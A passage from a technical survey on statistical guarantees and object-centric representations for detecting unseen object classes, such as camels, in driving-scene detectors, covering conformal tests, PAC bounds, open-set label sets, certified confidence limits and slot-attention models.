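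More groups would give finer control but would require more references. Two of the BDD100K groups have only 68 and 97 references, so the test never flags a box in either group at the 1% level. The bound holds only for the groups the developer defined. PLUM's groups are not based on class or lighting, so its false-alarm rate for motorcycles at night could be far above 5%.

### Several detections at once

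Boxes in one image are not independent, because they share the same weather, lighting and camera. An average false-alarm rate of 5% could mean that the system wrongly flags one box in every 20, or that it raises no false alarms in 19 images and then flags every pedestrian in a foggy one. A reference set of 10,000 boxes from 500 images also carries less information than one of 10,000 boxes from separate images.

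Lee and colleagues treat the boxes in an image as independent and acknowledge this as a limitation. One remedy is to pick one box at random from each reference image. If the images are exchangeable, the bound then holds for a randomly chosen box in a new image. But the developer discards most of the reference boxes, and an image with 50 pedestrians counts no more than an image with one.

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of boxes tested, even if the boxes are independent. If an image contains 20 known objects and each is tested at the 5% level, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of known objects among everything the system flags.

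The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with the limit k × α ÷ m, and flags every object up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit. Suppose an image has ten detections, α is 0.1, and the four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.015, 0.028 and 0.09, with the rest all above 0.1. The first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags three objects. Testing each object separately at the 10% level would have flagged four.

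Conformal p-values that share a reference set are slightly dependent, because unusually high reference scores lower all of them. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence. Their theorem requires the known objects to be independent of one another and of the reference data, so it does not cover pedestrians in the same fog or the same pedestrian in 30 consecutive frames.

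Flagging a lone unknown object among many known ones also takes a large reference set. With 1,000 detections and an α of 0.1, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0001, which requires a reference set of at least 9,999.

Other ways of combining p-values fail. Fisher's method sums their logarithms to test whether a batch contains any unknown objects, which might suit a car that collects unusual detections over many hours. But the p-values all depend on the same reference set. If that set is unrepresentative by chance, they all shift in the same direction, and the small shifts add up. Bates and colleagues show that for large batches with three new objects for every reference object, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time, and they derive a correction.

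### Missed novelties

Limiting how many unknown objects are missed requires some information about them. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) get this information from unlabelled data in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Their method needs a clean set, which contains only objects from known classes, and a mixed set, which also contains objects from unknown classes. The share of unknown objects in the mixed set, *a*, must be given. A fleet of cars could collect the mixed set by recording its detections.

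For a given threshold, let F_clean be the share of the clean set that the score accepts as known, and F_mixed the share of the mixed set. F_unknown is the share of unknown objects that the score accepts, which is the rate of missed novelties. The mixed set consists of known and unknown objects, so

F_mixed = (1 − a) × F_clean + a × F_unknown,

and therefore

F_unknown = (F_mixed − (1 − a) × F_clean) ÷ a.

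Suppose a is 0.1 and a threshold accepts 95% of the clean set and 86% of the mixed set. Then F_unknown = (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) ÷ 0.1 = 0.05. In a mixed set of 1,000 detections, the threshold accepts 860. About 855 of these should be known objects, so the other five are from the 100 unknown objects. The developer learns that the threshold misses 5% of unknown objects without knowing which detections those are.

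Liu and colleagues compute this estimate at every observed score and choose the most lenient threshold that keeps it at or below a target q. The guarantee holds however bad the score is, but a bad score causes many false alarms. With a random score, any threshold that misses 5% of unknown objects also accepts only 5% of known ones and flags the other 95% as unknown.

Division by a small number magnifies errors. If F_mixed had come out as 0.87 instead of 0.86, the estimate would have been 15% missed instead of 5%, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.1. With 1,000 mixed detections, chance alone produces errors of about that size. To guarantee with probability 1 − δ that the true rate of missed novelties is at most q + ε, Liu and colleagues require both sets to contain more than

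½ × ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1 ÷ ε)² × ((2 − a) ÷ a)²

examples. With a = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 315,000 detections in each set. With a = 0.01 it comes to about 35 million.

The formula is very conservative. In one simulation, each set had 10,000 examples, a tenth of the mixed set was unknown, and the target was 98%. The method detected 97.5% of unknown objects on average. Guaranteeing the rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached would have taken about 860,000 examples under the theorem. But the method does poorly with very small samples. With 100 examples and a 1% share of unknown objects, the mixed set held about one unknown object, and the average detection rate was 71%.

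### What if the share of unknown objects is wrong?

The table shows the estimate in the worked example when the true share is 0.1 but the developer uses a different value.

| Assumed share a | Estimated rate of missed novelties |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | −17.5% |
| 0.095 | 0.3% |
| 0.10 (correct) | 5% |
| 0.12 | 20% |

If the assumed share is too low, a threshold looks safer than it is, so the procedure chooses one that is too lenient and misses more unknown objects than the target allows. A developer would notice that an estimate of −17.5% is impossible, but could mistake 0.3% for an excellent result.

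If the assumed share of unknown objects is too high, the procedure chooses a stricter threshold. The guarantee still holds, provided every threshold accepts at least as large a fraction of the clean set as of the mixed set, but false alarms increase. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues measured this on six public datasets in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022). Overestimating the share by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by up to 24.6 points and the detection rate by up to 4.7 points. Even with the correct share, false-alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and the share.

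The share of unknown objects cannot be determined from the mixed data alone. If 10% of the objects are unknown, the same scores fit a share of 20% equally well if half of the supposedly unknown objects score exactly like known ones. One can estimate the smallest share that fits the data, but the guarantee needs an upper limit. Liu and colleagues tested nine ways of estimating the share and report that several gave usable results, but as of 2018 they had not found a method that provably never underestimates it.

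A developer could instead have people inspect a random sample of detections. If 100 of 1,000 are unknown objects, an upper limit for the share of unknown objects, with 95% confidence, is about 11.6%. But the developer could then also use the scores of those 100 labelled objects as references to set the threshold directly, without the formula. In that case, unlabelled data are useful mainly because they are much more plentiful.

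For an object detector, *a* has to be the share among detections, not among all objects on the street, because objects the detector misses have no scores. The mixed set will also include boxes on walls and shadows, which the developer has to either count as unknown or remove.

The known objects in the clean and mixed sets must come from the same distribution. If the clean images show clear weather and the mixed ones include fog, the formula attributes scores that mark pedestrians in fog as unfamiliar to unknown objects. It then underestimates how many unknown objects the threshold misses.

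Future unknown objects must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set, although the proportion of unknown objects may change. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a survey of insects in freshwater samples, but not where an adversary chooses the unknown objects. The guarantee also holds only on average over unknown objects. If camels make up 1% of them, a threshold could miss every camel and add only one percentage point to the miss rate, out of the five allowed. If the mixed set contains deer and goats but no camels, the guarantee does not cover camels.

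Unlabelled data can improve the score as well as the threshold. According to Liu and colleagues, Blanchard and colleagues showed in 2010 that the best test for separating clean data from unknown objects is the same as the best test for separating clean data from mixed data. The reason is that

p_mixed(x) ÷ p_clean(x) = (1 − a) + a × p_unknown(x) ÷ p_clean(x),

so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. The ratio on the right is the one that Bayes' rule requires and that a density model of known objects cannot provide. A developer could approximate it by training a classifier to tell the clean set from the mixed one. However, if the two sets come from different cameras, the classifier may simply learn to recognise the camera.

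### New classes and label sets

Conformal methods can also output a set of labels for each object. For each known class, the method computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the object belongs to that class. It keeps the classes whose p-value exceeds α, so an ambiguous box might receive the set "pedestrian, rider". If α is 0.1 and every object belongs to a known class, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

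A prediction set drawn from a fixed list of classes cannot contain "camel" if camels are not on the list. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that the share of sets containing the true class therefore cannot exceed one minus the probability of a new class. In one of their examples, after 100 labelled observations, the next one has a 50% chance of belonging to a new class. The sets are then correct at most half the time, even though the developer asked for 90%. A set may be empty, which a developer could treat as a warning, but the theorem does not establish how often camels produce empty sets.

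The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next observation belongs to a class not seen so far:

probability of a new class ≈ M₁ ÷ n,

where n is the number of observations and M₁ is the number of classes that occur exactly once. To see why, imagine n + 1 exchangeable observations. The last one is new if its class occurs only once among them all. Each observation is equally likely to be the last, so the probability is the expected number of classes that occur once, divided by n + 1.

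Suppose people name the object in each of 5,000 detections taken at random from many hours of driving. They find 4,600 objects from the detector's list and 400 others, and 25 classes occur exactly once. About 8% of detections then show objects from classes off the list, and about 0.5% (25 ÷ 5,000) should show objects from classes missing from the sample. Random sampling matters because a single camel would appear dozens of times in consecutive frames, and its class would not count among the 25.

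Xie and colleagues turn the estimate into a conformal p-value for the hypothesis that the next object belongs to a new class:

p-value = (M₁ + 1) ÷ (n + 1).

With 999 observations and 99 classes that occur once, the basic p-value is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 for every object, whatever it looks like. The improved version uses the object's features and counts only those of the 99 observations that look at least as typical of the common classes as the new object does. For an ordinary pedestrian the count might be 4, so the p-value would fall to 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005, and the method could safely treat her as belonging to a class it has seen.

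If the p-value is too high to rule out a new class, the method adds a "joker", which stands for every class not yet seen, to the label set. If the evidence against every class seen so far is strong, the method outputs only the joker. The developer divides the total error α between the usual label set and the two tests for new and familiar classes. The final set is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

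Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities, treating each person as a class and setting a target of 80%. The method reached the target at every sample size from 2,000 to 6,000 photographs. Ordinary label sets fell short when the sample was small and many people in the test were new.

This guarantee bounds the probability that an object is new and its set lacks a joker, which is much weaker than bounding the share of new objects whose sets lack one. If 0.5% of objects belong to new classes and the test for new classes has an error allowance of 5%, the method can leave the joker out of every set and stay well within the allowance.

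The assumption is also hard to meet for a detector. The labelled data and the new objects must be exchangeable, and every object must be labelled with its real class, however rare. If annotators box only the ten classes of BDD100K, the data contain thousands of examples of common classes and none of any other class. M₁ is then 0, so the estimated chance of a new class is 0 even on a road with many traffic cones, which are not among the ten classes. Exchangeability also fails if the developer collects the data in Sweden and the cars drive in Egypt, where camels are more common.

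### Certified limits on confidence

Other guarantees limit how confident an image classifier can be on certain inputs. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight path leading away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the logits change at constant rates.

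If two logits are 2t and t at distance t from the training data, the softmax gives the larger one a probability of 0.73 at t = 1 and 0.99995 at t = 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that the confidence of ReLU networks approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. Energy scores have the same problem, because the growing logits in this example make the input seem more and more familiar. A developer can prevent this by changing the network so that its class probabilities provably become equal far from the data.

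Interval bound propagation can also help limit confidence near given outliers. It gives every pixel a range instead of a single value and computes the resulting range of each later quantity. If a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through the whole network gives an upper limit on its confidence for every image within the pixel ranges. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein used this technique in 2020 to train classifiers with provably low confidence around outlier images.

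Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein described a more practical design in 2022. It combines an ordinary classifier with a separate network that estimates the probability g that an image comes from the known distribution. With N known classes,

p(class k) = g × p(class k given known) + (1 − g) ÷ N.

If interval bounds show that g is at most 0.05 everywhere around an outlier, then with ten classes no label can have a probability above 0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 10 = 0.145. This holds whatever the ordinary classifier outputs.

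These proofs guarantee little about unseen classes. If a certificate allows every pixel in a photograph of a camel to change by up to 1% of its range, it covers only slightly altered copies of that photograph. A photograph of another camel in another pose differs by far more than 1% in many pixels. The limit far from the data does not help either, because it concerns inputs with enormous values, while a camera's pixels have a fixed range. Within that range, a photograph of a camel is no farther from the training images than many photographs of pedestrians are from one another. Certificates for small pixel changes are useful against an attacker who slightly alters a picture of a known outlier to make the network confident.

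### The guarantees compared

| Quantity bounded | Data needed | Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average false-alarm rate (conformal p-value) | Reference detections of known objects | References and new known objects are exchangeable | Fog, a new camera, references from training images |
| False-alarm rate for each box size and edge contact (PLUM) | Enough references in every group | Exchangeable within each group | The same changes, and dependence between boxes in one image |
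| Expected share of known objects among those flagged (Benjamini–Hochberg) | A large reference set | Known objects are independent of one another and of the references | Several boxes from one image, or repeated frames of one object |
| Missed novelties among detected unknown objects (Liu and colleagues) | Clean detections, a large unlabelled mixed set, and an upper limit on the share of unknowns | Known objects are alike in both sets, and future unknown objects resemble those in the mixed set | A share set too low, new kinds of unknown objects, an adversary |
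| Share of label sets that lack the correct label or a joker (Xie and colleagues) | A sample with the real class of every object | Sample and new objects are exchangeable | A fixed label list, or a move to a place with other classes |
| Confidence near given outliers | The outlier images and a network built for certification | The new image lies within the certified pixel ranges | A different photograph of the same class |
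| Confidence far from the data | A modified network | The input is extremely far from the training images | Any ordinary photograph |

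## What do object-centric representations contribute?

An ordinary detector searches an image for the classes on its label list. An object-centric model instead divides the image into parts without labels and describes each part with its own vector, called a slot. In a picture of a camel and its handler on a road, one slot would ideally describe the camel, another the handler and a third the road. Since the model has no label list, it is never trained to treat a camel as background.

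Slots could help with unseen classes by separating an unfamiliar object from its surroundings, preventing it from distorting the representations of nearby objects, or revealing that it is new. The evidence for separation is fairly good. The evidence about nearby objects comes from simple artificial scenes, and there is very little evidence on whether slots reveal novelty.

### How Slot Attention divides an image

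Most current slot models build on Slot Attention, an algorithm that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each also encoding its position. The algorithm then draws K slot vectors from a Gaussian whose mean and spread the model learns during training, and refines them over three rounds.

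Each round starts by measuring the similarity M between every feature and every slot. This is the dot product of the two vectors after learned linear transformations, divided by the square root of their length. A softmax across the slots turns the similarities into shares:

share of feature i that goes to slot j = exp(Mᵢⱼ) ÷ (exp(Mᵢ₁) + … + exp(Mᵢₖ)).

The shares of each feature add up to 1, so one slot can gain only if others lose. Locatello and colleagues describe this as competition between the slots. The algorithm then computes a weighted average of the features for each slot, in which a feature's weight is its share divided by the slot's total share. Here is an example with three features and two slots:

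| Feature | Similarity to slot A | Similarity to slot B | Share of slot A | Weight in slot A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel's hump | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Camel's leg | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Road | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Finally, a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous value. Slot A now resembles the camel more closely, so it usually gets a larger share of the camel's features in the next round. The procedure is similar to soft k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to cluster centres and moving the centres. Unlike in k-means, the model learns both the similarity measure and the update.

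All slots start from the same distribution and use the same learned transformations, so no slot is reserved for a particular class. A slot that held a car in one image can hold a camel in the next. A user can also change the number of slots after training.

The model learns by reconstructing its input. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, which sets how much that picture counts at each pixel. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the weighted sum of the pictures is the reconstruction. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original image, without using object labels. The model has to fit the image into a few short vectors, which is easier if each vector describes a region whose pixels have something in common.

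Locatello and colleagues measured the results with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares the model's grouping of pixels with the correct grouping, based on which pairs of pixels each puts together. A perfect grouping scores 100% and a random one about 0%. On three sets of simple artificial scenes, Slot Attention scored 98.8%, 91.3% and 99.5%, the last excluding one outlying run. An ordinary network in place of Slot Attention scored 60.4%, 60.3% and 25.1%.

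### From coloured shapes to photographs

This training method fails on photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) suggests that matching colours is the quickest way to reduce the pixel error, but this separates objects only if each has a distinct colour. On COCO photographs, Slot Attention produced groupings unrelated to the objects. Starting from a strong pretrained encoder did not help, and the masks were stripes.

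The paper's own model, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention, but its decoder reconstructs feature vectors instead of pixels. A frozen network, pretrained on ImageNet images without their labels by a method called DINO, computes one vector for each patch of the image. These vectors vary less within an object than colours do, so sunlit and shaded fur on the same camel may have similar features even though the pixels differ.

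DINOSAUR's performance seems to depend mainly on the choice of target. It worked about equally well with an encoder trained from scratch, as long as it still reconstructed pretrained features. DINOSAUR correctly located at least one object in 67.2% of a set of COCO images, compared with 58.8% for TokenCut, an earlier method that also uses no labels.

A developer has to choose the number of slots in advance, and this number affects whether objects stay whole or split into parts. One type of decoder tended to put similar objects in the same slot, so two camels might share one, while a simpler type was better at keeping them apart.

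DINOSAUR uses no class names, but its target features come from ImageNet, which includes camels. Success on a camel would therefore not show that DINOSAUR can separate kinds of objects absent from its training data.

### Separating unfamiliar objects

Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*, tested how well slot models divide images into objects on datasets they had not trained on. Their benchmark has 25,323 images from eight datasets, ranging from artificial scenes to everyday photographs. They also introduced FT-DINOSAUR, which improves DINOSAUR by fine-tuning its encoder on COCO while a frozen copy of the original encoder supplies the target features.

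They report foreground ARI (FG-ARI) and mean best overlap (mBO). FG-ARI is the adjusted Rand index computed only on pixels that belong to objects. mBO is the average intersection over union between each object and the predicted mask that best matches it. Suppose a mask covers a whole camel and an equal area of road. FG-ARI ignores the road, so the camel can still count as perfectly separated, but its intersection over union is only 0.5.

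FT-DINOSAUR averaged an FG-ARI of 67.8% and an mBO of 42.5% across the benchmark. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large segmentation model trained on over a billion annotated masks, reached 76.1% and 73.2%. The slot model is fairly good at telling objects apart but much worse at finding their outlines. On most of the other datasets, fine-tuning on COCO worked about as well as fine-tuning on each dataset directly, so what the model learned carries over to new kinds of images.

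*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) asks whether slots are still the best way to separate objects. It compares slot models with SAM and with High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), which was trained on only about 151,000 images with annotated masks. Neither segmentation model needs class names. The test images come from MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two sets of artificial scenes built from about 1,000 scanned objects, with 3 to 10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E.

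| Model | Trained with masks? | MOVi-C, FG-ARI / mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI / mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | no | 67.0% / 34.5% | 71.1% / 24.2% |
| SlotDiffusion | no | 66.9% / 43.6% | 67.6% / 26.4% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | no | 73.3% / 44.2% | 71.1% / 29.9% |
| HQES | yes | 79.3% / 65.4% | 87.2% / 63.8% |
| SAM | yes | 79.7% / 73.5% | 84.7% / 69.7% |

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects, and that researchers should now study what separated objects are useful for. They also report a consistent lack of evidence for some popular claims about object-centric models, such as that these models learn from fewer examples.

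There are two arguments for slots. The first is that slot models need no annotated masks, which matters for images such as medical scans, where masks are expensive. The second, which Didolkar and colleagues had already pointed out, is that a slot model outputs a vector for each object, while SAM outputs only masks. Rubinstein and colleagues get vectors from masks by cutting out each masked object and running a separate image encoder on it, which takes more computation but works with any encoder.

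Part of SAM's lead also comes from its size and its ability to vary the number of masks it outputs. When Didolkar and colleagues limited a smaller version of SAM to the same number of masks as the slot models, its FG-ARI on COCO was 12.1%, compared with 48.8% for FT-DINOSAUR. But real streets contain varying numbers of objects, so a method that can handle this has an advantage. *QASA* (2026) proposes a version of Slot Attention that adapts the number of slots.

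None of these tests holds out object classes. The datasets are new to the model, but they can include classes it saw in training, such as chairs. Many of the scanned objects in MOVi may have no close counterpart in COCO, but the averages do not show how the models did on those objects. The results make it likely that a slot or segmentation model would separate a camel from the road, but they do not measure how much worse it would do on a camel than on a pedestrian.

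A developer would also have to find the camel among the outputs. A slot model assigns every feature to some slot, so it cannot leave out a camel the way a detector can. But it also assigns slots to road, sky and shadows, and nothing in a slot marks its content as an object, so the developer still needs something like the objectness scores that open-world detectors learn.

Small objects are also a problem. At the standard resolution, FT-DINOSAUR divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide, each patch would be 120 pixels wide, so a distant camel could share a patch with the road and a fence. A final stage of training at higher resolution increases the grid to 37 × 37, which would make each patch about 52 pixels wide.

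### One unfamiliar object among familiar ones

An unfamiliar object, such as a camel on the road, should not make a system worse at recognising the pedestrian next to it. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) tested this for an earlier generation of slot models in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. They trained four object-centric models, including Slot Attention, on five sets of artificial scenes, with ten runs for each combination. For comparison, they trained two variational autoencoders (VAEs), which describe the whole image in a single vector, on the same sets with five runs for each combination, bringing the total to 250 trained models.

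They then changed one object in each test scene in a way the models had not seen in training. They gave some objects a random new colour and others the texture of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. In a dataset of simple flat shapes, they added a triangle, the closest of these changes to an unseen class.

A new colour or shape usually had little effect on how well the models separated the objects, but the new texture sometimes made the separation moderately worse. To find out what information the slots still contained, Dittadi and colleagues trained small networks on 10,000 images to predict each object's properties, such as position, size and colour, from its slot. On 2,000 test images, the predictions were nearly as good as before for the unchanged objects but often much worse for the changed object.

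Retraining the small networks on scenes with changed objects did not help much. If the networks had only needed to adjust to unfamiliar slots, retraining should have restored their performance, so the slots for those objects seem to have lost some of the information. In a street scene, this would mean that a system could still rely on the pedestrian's slot but not on the camel's.

The study does not establish that slots are why the other objects were unaffected. The VAEs showed a similar pattern, but their predictions were often so close to uninformed guesses that Dittadi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. A detector such as Faster R-CNN also processes each box separately, so its predictions for neighbouring objects may be somewhat protected even without slots.

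The protection also depended on the change affecting only one object. When Dittadi and colleagues cropped the images and enlarged what remained, the models often became considerably worse at separating objects, and predictions from the slots also got worse. The study did not include fog, but fog affects the whole image, so it is closer to this kind of change than to a single new object.

### Removing misleading backgrounds

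Separating an object from its surroundings can also help a classifier that relies too much on the background. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with a procedure called OCCAM. It divides an image into masks, paints everything outside each mask grey, crops the result and classifies it with CLIP. It then selects one mask as the main object and uses CLIP's label for it.

Choosing the mask was the difficult step. The table shows accuracy for two ways of choosing it. The first picks the mask that gives the correct label the highest probability, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the label. The second, which can be used in practice, picks the mask about which five versions of CLIP are least uncertain on average. The Waterbirds figures are for the worst-performing group of images.

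| Method | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on the whole image | 83.6% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| FT-DINOSAUR masks, chosen with the correct label | 92.1% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| HQES masks, chosen with the correct label | 96.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |
| FT-DINOSAUR masks, chosen by uncertainty | 83.8% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| HQES masks, chosen by uncertainty | 86.8% | 88.6% | 60.4% |

On ImageNet-D, whose backgrounds cause CLIP to make many errors, masks helped a great deal even without the correct label. On ImageNet-9, choosing masks by uncertainty gave worse results than using no masks. HQES masks gave better results than slot masks in every comparison in the table.

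In another test, Rubinstein and colleagues used pictures of animals against typical and unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 percentage points less accurate on those with unusual backgrounds. When the researchers removed the backgrounds with HQES masks, again using the correct label to choose the mask, the gap was still 8.5 points. They infer that the pictures with unusual backgrounds are also harder for other reasons.

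All these images show known classes. The results suggest that masks could reduce false alarms on a pedestrian in an unusual place, but they do not show whether masks make an unseen class, such as a camel, easier to flag.

### Do slots reveal that an object is new?

None of the slot studies described so far tests whether slots can be used to detect objects from unseen classes. Slot Attention assigns features to slots by similarity, in the same way for seen and unseen classes, so a separate method is needed to tell whether an object's class is new.

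One candidate is the reconstruction error, because a model that has learned to reconstruct cars and pedestrians may reconstruct a camel less accurately. A developer could compute an error for each slot by averaging the squared pixel errors, weighted by the slot's mask. Averaging over the whole image would hide the errors of most small objects. Suppose a camel covers 2% of an image and its error is 0.03, while the error everywhere else is 0.01. The average for the image is then 0.0104, only 4% higher than without the camel, but the error for the camel's slot is three times the normal level.

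Dittadi and colleagues measured reconstruction error on their changed scenes, though not as a novelty score. They report that it followed much the same pattern as object separation, which usually changed very little when an object had a new colour or shape. This is discouraging for using reconstruction error as a novelty score, but they measured it over the whole image, which might have hidden a larger error in a single slot.

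A low reconstruction error would not prove that an object is familiar, either. A flexible decoder may reconstruct a camel it has never seen, just as the diffusion model in Li and colleagues' tests could reconstruct unfamiliar textures. The model might also divide the camel between two slots and reconstruct each part well. Conversely, a pedestrian in a finely patterned coat may have a high error because the pattern is hard to reproduce.

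The reconstruction error also depends heavily on the decoder. In DINOSAUR's results on COCO, changing the decoder reduced the average error from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same kind of images. Training usually aims to improve reconstruction, but a model that reconstructed everything perfectly would have zero error on both camels and pedestrians.

A developer could also score each slot vector by its distance from labelled examples of known objects. This might reduce the influence of the background on the score, but it would still miss an object from an unseen class, such as a camel, if its slot vector resembled those of known objects.

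Rubinstein and colleagues come closest to a direct test, but they used cut-out objects instead of slots and tested whether common novelty scores can tell objects from background. They treated the main objects in ImageNet photographs as known and pieces of background as unknown. The average uncertainty of five CLIP models had an AUROC of 89.6%, and every score they tried exceeded 80%. These results don't show whether the scores can tell one kind of object from another, such as a dog from a camel. The high AUROC was misleading even for choosing masks, the score's intended purpose, since masks chosen by the same uncertainty made CLIP less accurate on ImageNet-9.

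*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) draws on Slot Attention to detect unfamiliar images by looking at how objects combine. But co-occurrence is a property of the scene, not of a single object. A sofa in the middle of a road is an unusual combination even if both are familiar, and a camel could easily stand in a field where a horse would, even if the detector has never seen a camel.

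### What a theorem guarantees about slots

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that under certain conditions a model must learn one slot for each object, even without labels. This is called an identifiability theorem because it shows that the images alone are enough to identify the hidden quantities behind them.

The theorem assumes that each scene contains K objects, each described by M hidden numbers, or latents, such as position, size and colour. A function f, the generator, turns all K × M numbers into an image. It must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so that no two settings of the numbers give the same image. It must meet two further conditions.

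The generator must be compositional, meaning each pixel depends on the latents of at most one object. If a small movement of the camel changes a pixel, no small change to the handler may affect that pixel. A pixel can belong to different objects in different scenes.

It must also be irreducible, which prevents two separate things from counting as one object. For any group of pixels, Brady and colleagues count how many independent ways small changes to the latents can alter it. In mathematical terms, this is the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latents. An object is irreducible if every division of its pixels into two groups, S₁ and S₂, satisfies

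rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂).

Suppose three numbers describe a camel's position and colour, and all three affect both its head and its body. The head and the body each have rank 3, but together they also have rank 3, which is less than the sum of their ranks, 6. They share information, so this division does not split the camel into two objects. If the camel and its handler were treated as a single object with six latents, each would have rank 3 and together they would have rank 6. The combined rank would equal the sum of the separate ranks, so the pair would fail the test for being a single object.

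The theorem concerns a model that turns images into K slots of M numbers each. If the model is smooth and invertible, and its decoder is compositional too, then each of its slots corresponds to exactly one object:

slot j = hₖ(latents of object k),

where hₖ is some smooth, invertible function. The order of the slots is arbitrary, and the model may encode the latents in any invertible way. One model might store position and size as separate numbers, and another might store their sum and difference.

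The proof works by counting capacity. With two objects and three latents each, the model has exactly six numbers to represent the scene. One slot of three numbers cannot hold both the camel and its handler, which together need six. If the model splits the camel between two slots, the shared information has to appear in both, so the camel takes up more than three numbers and too few remain for the handler.

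This argument fails if the slots have more capacity than they need, as they do in most practical models. Brady and colleagues trained three existing types of model on scenes with up to four simple shapes, using 16-dimensional slots for shapes that had only five latents each. Models with accurate reconstructions and nearly compositional decoders still tended to match slots to objects better, as the theorem suggests. But the slots also seemed to contain information about other objects, which presumably had little effect on the decoder's output. That information would still affect a distance score, so a pedestrian's novelty score might change because a camel was standing nearby.

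In a controlled test that met the theorem's conditions more closely, Brady and colleagues trained 180 models on artificial data with two, three or five objects. They added a penalty for every output that depended on more than one slot. Models with a low penalty and a low reconstruction error recovered the correct slots, even when the properties of different objects were correlated. The theorem allows such correlations, so it does not matter that camels and handlers often appear together.

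Photographs violate the conditions where a pixel depends on more than one object. A pixel in a shop window can depend on both the mannequin behind the glass and the camel reflected in it. Where a car partly hides the camel, pixels along the car's edge depend on both. Brady and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also point out that many slot models ignore the order of the slots, so several arrangements of the same slots produce the same image and the generator is not strictly invertible.

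The theorem does not involve labels, so it cannot establish which objects belong to known classes. It also assumes that the training scenes cover every possible setting of the latents. If no setting in the training scenes produces a camel, the theorem does not guarantee anything about how the model will represent one. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady et al., 2023) extends the guarantees to new combinations, which the next section covers.

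Even for objects within its scope, the theorem guarantees nothing about distances. Invertibility means that objects with different latents always get different slots, which an ordinary classifier does not ensure. But the function hₖ can stretch or squeeze the space between objects. Suppose a single latent lies between 0 and 1 for pedestrians and between 5 and 6 for camels. A model could keep the pedestrian values unchanged and shift the camel values to start at 1.01. It would still satisfy the theorem, but the gap between the classes would shrink from 4 to 0.01. A developer who knew the minimum distance between known and unknown objects in the true latents therefore could not use it as a threshold on the slots.

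## Does compositional generalisation reach new object classes?

Compositional generalisation reaches a new object class only when training has covered every element that makes up the class. The term means correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar elements, such as a bus beside a cyclist when the training images showed each only with other things. Several theorems guarantee such behaviour under stated conditions. They can help with a new class such as camels only if a camel is a combination of familiar elements rather than a new element.

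### New combinations and new elements

Suppose every picture has one of three vehicles on the left (a = 1, 2 or 3) and one of three people on the right (b = 1, 2 or 3). To keep the arithmetic short, a single number describes each picture, its total brightness. The vehicle and the person each contribute a fixed amount:

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b).

Training shows five of the nine possible pictures:

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
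|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 20 | 23 | 24 |
| a = 2 | 30 | ? | ? |
| a = 3 | 50 | ? | ? |

The other four follow from

f(a, b) = f(a, 1) + f(1, b) − f(1, 1).

For example, f(2, 2) = 30 + 23 − 20 = 33, and the remaining three are 34, 53 and 54. The saving grows with the number of elements. With 100 vehicles and 100 people, 199 pictures would determine the values for all 10,000 combinations.

Now suppose a camel (a = 4) replaces the vehicle. None of the five pictures involves g(4), so g(4) could be any number, and the additive structure doesn't help predict pictures of the camel. One picture of the camel with person 1 would be enough to predict the camel with persons 2 and 3, because the formula would then work for a = 4 too.

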